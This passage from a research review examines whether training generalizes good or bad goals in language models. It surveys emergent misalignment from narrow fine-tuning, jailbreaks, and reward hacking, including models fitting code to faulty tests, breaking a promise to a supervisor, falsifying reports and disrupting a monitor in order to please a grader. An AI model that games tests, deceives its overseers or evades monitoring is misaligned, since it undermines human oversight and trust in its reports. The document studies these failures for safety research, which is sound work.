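Fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples about one subject changed behaviour on many others. This is encouraging for the pointer argument, because such a broad change from so little data is hard to explain unless the model already had a concept that connected those subjects. Soligo and colleagues could also make a 14-billion-parameter model misbehave without training it, by adding a vector of 5,120 numbers to its activations. Wang and colleagues got emergent misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers, which they take as a sign that the behaviour is "easy to specify", since reward carries much less information than written examples. If a model's concept of harmful behaviour is this easy to turn into a policy, its concept of good behaviour might be too.

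Discouragingly, the model learned a concept much broader than the data. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. Developers who wanted only the narrow behaviour would have got a model that learned the wrong rule, even though their data demonstrated the right one. To prevent this, they would have had to keep using information from outside medicine until training ended.

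In the worked model's terms, pretraining gave the broad rule a large head start. This helps developers who want a broad disposition, if their examples happen to bring out the right one, but it hurts those who want a rule with limits, because the model's concept may have different limits from the ones they intend. Developers therefore need to know what a strong prior favours before they can take reassurance from it.

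### Selecting a character

Wang and colleagues tried to identify the concept that fine-tuning had drawn on. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that often correspond to recognizable themes, on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Changes in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the datasets they compared.

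They conclude that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a bad character because doing so makes those answers more likely, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects from a repertoire of characters. If training selects a whole character, the model may acquire aims that no training example showed, and the pointer argument has to account for that possibility.

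The effect might instead be a loss of restraint. Giordani interprets it as an erosion of earlier safety training. The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the insecure code. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers", which is strange for GPT-4o but hardly malicious. However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so eroded safety training can't be the whole explanation.

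A different challenge comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness". Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation between distance and score of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the score always fell as distance rose. When they instead told four of the original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, although it varied widely between models.

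The −0.73 correlation overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer where it was strongest. A persona could also explain the pattern, if the bad character appears more readily in situations like those in training.

Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence for such "conditional personas". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to put its answer in a Python template, the rate was 25%. With the same template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient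 and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The harmless examples in these mixtures distinguished "always be harmful" from narrower rules, and the models learned a narrower rule, but it was still broader than the one in the data. The fish examples taught the model to poison recipes, but it also gave other kinds of harmful advice whenever the subject was fishing or the sea. Mixing in harmless examples therefore limited where the models applied the broad concept of harmfulness, but did not narrow the concept itself.

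### How much holds up

Some early claims about a single, universal concept of misalignment now look too strong. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from the activations of each of several fine-tuned models. These directions had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing one model's direction could also reduce misalignment in models trained on other datasets.

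Li, Dai and colleagues got similar results only when the datasets had similar formats. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, reduced the misalignment rate by about half on average, although the content was the same.

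Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded items from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour b, they measured

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)},$$

where r_b is how often the behaviour occurs, M is the model before fine-tuning and M′ is the model afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the fine-tuned model always shows the behaviour.

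The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. The adapters may have had little effect on the Qwen model because they left an important part of its unusual architecture unchanged. That explanation doesn't apply to Gemma-4-31B, which still scored only 0.079, mostly from deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

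The usual eight questions measured the overall amount of change in a model reasonably well, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on the original insecure-code dataset gave a score of 0.00 on the usual questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. If fine-tuning had given the models a single "evil" character, their behaviour profiles would have been more uniform.

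Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. The model's existing concepts therefore seem to influence where misbehaviour spreads, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

These results do not undermine the basic inference. Small, narrow updates can change behaviour on many unrelated subjects, and in the cases researchers have compared directly, models learn a broad rule rather than a narrow one under ordinary training. But the evidence no longer supports the claims that every harmful dataset selects the same concept or that every model responds the same way. This makes the effect less useful to the pointer argument, which depends on developers knowing which concept their data will select.

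### Whether good behaviour spreads as easily

If a little bad data brings out a broadly bad character, a little good data might have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning their misaligned GPT-4o on good examples. Training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from code. They call this "emergent re-alignment".

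In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust this recovery is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the model recovered within about 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. They write in the abstract that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but in the caption to the relevant graph they describe the model as recovering soon after the lengths were matched. The experiment at least shows that the apparent resistance to further misalignment came from a superficial feature of the data, the difference in answer length.

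Further training can also appear to remove misalignment without fully removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Models that looked aligned on standard test questions could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code training. The second round of training had mostly taught them to behave well in ordinary conversation.

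Even a full recovery wouldn't show that narrow good data can create good behaviour. GPT-4o had extensive post-training before anyone misaligned it, so the good examples may only have restored a character that was already there. A better test would start with a model that lacks a well-established good character, train it on good behaviour in one domain, and see whether its behaviour also improves in other domains.

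The control models in Domingues and colleagues' study come closer to such a test. They were trained on the same prompts as the misaligned models but with good answers, and their overall behaviour barely changed. Deception could have fallen a lot, since the original models gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time. But the models could probably already give answers much like the good ones, in which case they had little to learn from the training. The average change could also be near zero because one behaviour improved while another got worse.

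Some apparently good data even makes models worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions and found some broad misalignment, though less than with the lowest-voted answers. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment and incoherence after a few steps of training on harmless human-written data. They also found that the usual test detected misalignment only once bad examples made up 25% of a health advice dataset or 75% of a code dataset, although the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. These results give little reason to expect narrow good data to affect models as strongly as narrow bad data, at least in models that already behave fairly well.

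### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, seem to count against the pointer argument. A model that helps someone build a weapon because the request is phrased as a story may still have an accurate concept of harm. If training had made avoiding harm the model's goal, and this goal generalized as well as the concept, the change of wording shouldn't have mattered.

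One reply is that people search hard for jailbreaks, so finding one shows that the goal fails somewhere, but not that it fails often. Similarly, an agent's performance in a single maze chosen by an adversary is little evidence of its average performance. This reply reduces the concern about ordinary use, but not about situations where other people, or the model's own search for ways to complete a task, keep producing unusual cases.

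Another reply is that a jailbreak may replace the assistant with a different character, so the assistant's goal hasn't generalized badly because the assistant is no longer producing the answers. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. This reply may accurately describe what happens inside the model, but the system as a whole would behave well only if reward made the good character persist as well as giving it good goals.

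Jailbreaks also involve a different failure from emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark were largely unchanged. A successful jailbreak may therefore need no malicious goal. The model could be following "do what the user asks", a proxy that agrees with the intended goal on most requests.

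As with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, the cause could be either goal misgeneralization or a faulty reward. The wording might also keep the model from recognizing the harm, in which case its concept of harm failed to generalize. Researchers could check for this by asking the same model, in a neutral prompt, whether the disguised request is harmful.

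## Evidence from language models trained by reward

A reward scores a model's answer, but the same answer can have different causes. A model that solves a coding problem may be pursuing the task, trying to satisfy the rating process, or doing what it already tended to do before reward training. Experiments in mathematics and coding, where a program usually checks the answers, give some evidence about which of these causes the reward strengthens.

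### Improvement under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems.

| An answer earned the reward if it... | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| was correct | 29.1 |
| matched the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
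| matched that answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| won a random draw with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability that an answer received the random reward. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%, though at different speeds. When no answer received the reward, nothing changed, because all the advantages were zero. Training on a single problem with the correct answer, a method from earlier research, raised accuracy by 26.0 points.

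Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code, which it probably picked up in pretraining. Before the reward training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28% of those without code. (One of their tables gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score.) After training on random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its solutions. Making it begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without further training.

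With true rewards, by contrast, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. It therefore seems to have learned something from true rewards that it didn't learn from the other rewards.

The false rewards did little for models that had no useful habit to strengthen. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions in words. Rewarding it for the format of its answers made it less accurate. When Shao and colleagues withheld that reward from answers containing code, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points.

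### Why a random reward changes anything

Random rewards should push a model in no particular direction on average, so Shao and colleagues think the direction comes from clipping, a limit on how far training can change a token's probability before the model writes new answers. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the ceiling at 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. The limit could therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

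Other researchers dispute this explanation. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes work that found the bias from clipping too small to carry a signal. The same work found gains in some models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the models' strength.

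The model may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that true rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

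The starting score is doubtful too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen but not for Llama. It also found that the official chat template made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate, so the model's starting score was probably too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one that reported the original experiment. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with good prompting.

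All these explanations give pretraining a large role, whether it supplied a useful method, the answers themselves or an ability that the first prompt didn't bring out. A model that improves after reinforcement learning hasn't necessarily learned to do what was rewarded. This isn't goal misgeneralization, because the rewards were random or incorrect. It isn't a typical specification failure either, because rewarding wrong answers made the model more accurate instead of teaching it to give wrong answers.

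The result also differs from the worked model, in which rewards with no information leave the odds between two goals unchanged. In this case, a tendency that was already common became nearly universal. If goals behave the same way, an ambiguous reward could turn a slight preference for either a proxy or the intended goal into a strong one. But writing code is a way of solving problems, not a goal, so this is only an analogy.

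### Correct rewards that teach the wrong lesson

The experiment on answer positions described earlier is the closest language-model equivalent of the coin game. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* makes this comparison itself. Option A was the correct answer in the biased training set, and the models learned to choose by position. Their written reasoning also became less consistent with the option they selected, and their behaviour changed on types of data not used in training. The reward was correct, so this is goal misgeneralization, although "choose option A" is a very simple goal.

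*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which every training example counted against the unwanted behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass all the tests only by fitting its code to the faulty one, which is a form of reward hacking. The experiment had three steps:

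1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They kept only honest solutions, choosing from ten attempts at each problem and checking the results with another model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction to cheat removed, then tested it on new problems of the same kind.

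The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction during fine-tuning, cheating fell, as one would expect after training on honest solutions.

The likely explanation is that fine-tuning also taught the model the reasoning that came before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. It had reasoned this way because of the instruction, but fine-tuning without the instruction taught it to do so unprompted. On new problems, that reasoning sometimes led it to cheat.

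Another possibility is that the examples carried hidden traces of the instruction that only a model of the same kind could pick up. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation.

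Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization is debatable. The post says it doesn't, because the training problems were the same kind as the test problems and made the right behaviour unambiguous. One commenter replied that filtering out the dishonest answers had created a difference between training and testing. In any case, the labels were right, so this isn't a specification failure.

The worked model doesn't easily explain this result, because it treats an honest solution to a problem with a faulty test as evidence against cheating. All 146 examples were proxy-distinguishing in that sense. But a network learns from the whole text, not only from which outcomes its developers approve, and the reasoning in that text can favour a goal that the outcome counts against.

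The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but policy-gradient training could have a similar effect, since it gives every token in a successful answer, including the reasoning, the same advantage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, the model writes its answers and trains on them under the same prompt, so the mismatch that produced the effect here is absent. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They observed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they didn't try training on the solutions without the reasoning.

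Alex Turner, who first suggested that perfect labels might still cause misgeneralization, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter distinguished two versions of that claim. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write it again, which is clearly true. The second is that training on an answer strengthens the internal process that originally produced it. This doesn't follow from the first, because the network may find an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment supports only the first version.

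### What a model learns when cheating pays

When training rewards cheating, the cheating itself is a specification failure. Whatever else the model learns has to be considered separately, since the reward may not cover behaviour on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers don't intend can lead to emergent misalignment.

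Jose and Stastny independently reproduced this effect in a simple, openly available coding environment, with four or five training runs in each condition. Models that learned to exploit the flawed tests also behaved worse on unrelated evaluations. Models trained in environments where the exploits didn't work were less misaligned, which suggests that the cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the broader misalignment.

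Changing the training instructions also reduced the spread. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable or requested, then leave it out when they use the model. Training still rewards cheating, but the cheating now fits "do what the instructions allow" as well as "cheat when it is rewarded". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the instruction moves the trigger for bad behaviour outside the model's normal range of prompts. This weakens the link between the flawed part of the reward and the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

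The experiment with perfect labels had the opposite effect to inoculation prompting. In that experiment, the model reasoned about passing tests because of an instruction, and removing the instruction from the training prompt taught it to reason that way by default. With inoculation prompting, the model cheats with permission, so training does less to make it cheat without permission. In both cases, the instructions in the training prompt affect how the model generalizes, even when training reinforces the same outcomes.

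This supports part of the pointer argument, because the instruction can only help a model that understands it. A coin agent trained from scratch couldn't use a sentence explaining that its reward was flawed. But the same rewards can produce a broadly misaligned model or a better-behaved one, so the reward leaves much of the model's behavior undetermined. The protection is probably limited too, because training still connects the cheating to the instruction. The cheating may return when a later prompt resembles the instruction, much like the conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues found.

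Telling a model before reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable was less effective than telling it during training. The synthetic texts that failed to protect Jose and Stastny's model even raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly on an evaluation of whether the model would disrupt a monitoring system. Adding the instruction during reinforcement learning helped these models too. A belief the model can state when asked may influence training less than a reminder in every prompt.

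A model's abilities before reinforcement learning also affect whether it learns to reward hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) introduces a testbed where researchers can check both whether a program passes the tests and whether it solves the mathematical problem. Models learned to reward hack when just 1% of the supervised examples contained it. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original domain. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it from reward, and that Llama 3.1-8B resisted hacking even after preparation that worked on Qwen models of similar size.

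### Pursuing the task or pleasing the grader

When the grader is right, a model that pursues the task behaves the same way as one that tries to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the automatic grader preferred some coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the models no such behaviour to imitate.

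The researchers needed two parties with opposite preferences because a model told only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too. Let p be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the alternative, and let q be how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. They measured the difference in log-odds:

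$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a model uses a style almost always or almost never.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which party each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding evaluations. One likely reason is that the original model already favoured the grader.

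They then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps measured in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

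A test of honesty gave more worrying results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

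The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader rewarded. If its only goal had been to finish the task, it would have broken its promise under both sets of documents. If its goal had been to follow OpenAI's leadership, it would have kept its promise when the leadership wanted honesty. The result fits the worry that "please the rating process" is one of the goals a rich world model adds.

How often the models wrote about graders was a poor guide to this difference. Both checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on a separate set of evaluations, but beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint much more than the earlier one in the honesty tests.

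### More reward and wrong reward

The o3 checkpoints are the best available evidence on what happens when the same pretrained model gets more reward training. More training made the model more responsive to the grader, and nothing suggests that it became more motivated by what its developers wanted. This doesn't show that more *information* about the intended goal would have the same effect, since the extra training may have included few episodes in which satisfying the grader and doing the intended task earned different rewards.

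Whether to call this goal misgeneralization depends on whether the rewards in the o3 run were right, which is unclear. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that models also reasoned more about how they were graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as saying that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the range of training they examined. If it was also very rare throughout the run that Højmark and colleagues studied, most of that run's rewards were probably right, and goal misgeneralization is the better description. But rare errors can teach a model to attend to the grader, and observers may have missed successful hacks.

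Reward that is clearly wrong has a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward until they learned to tamper with the tests. On short programming tasks, changing the original gpt-oss-120b's beliefs about the grader's preference shifted its use of one coding style by an average of 33 percentage points. In the reward-hacking version, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so training on the flawed reward seems to have taught them a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

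The measurements have several weaknesses. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. The documents also changed more than the model's beliefs, since both sets made the early o3 checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps by making honesty more prominent. And because the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how strongly the released model followed its grader, or whether safety training would remove the tendency or only teach the model that graders reward honesty.
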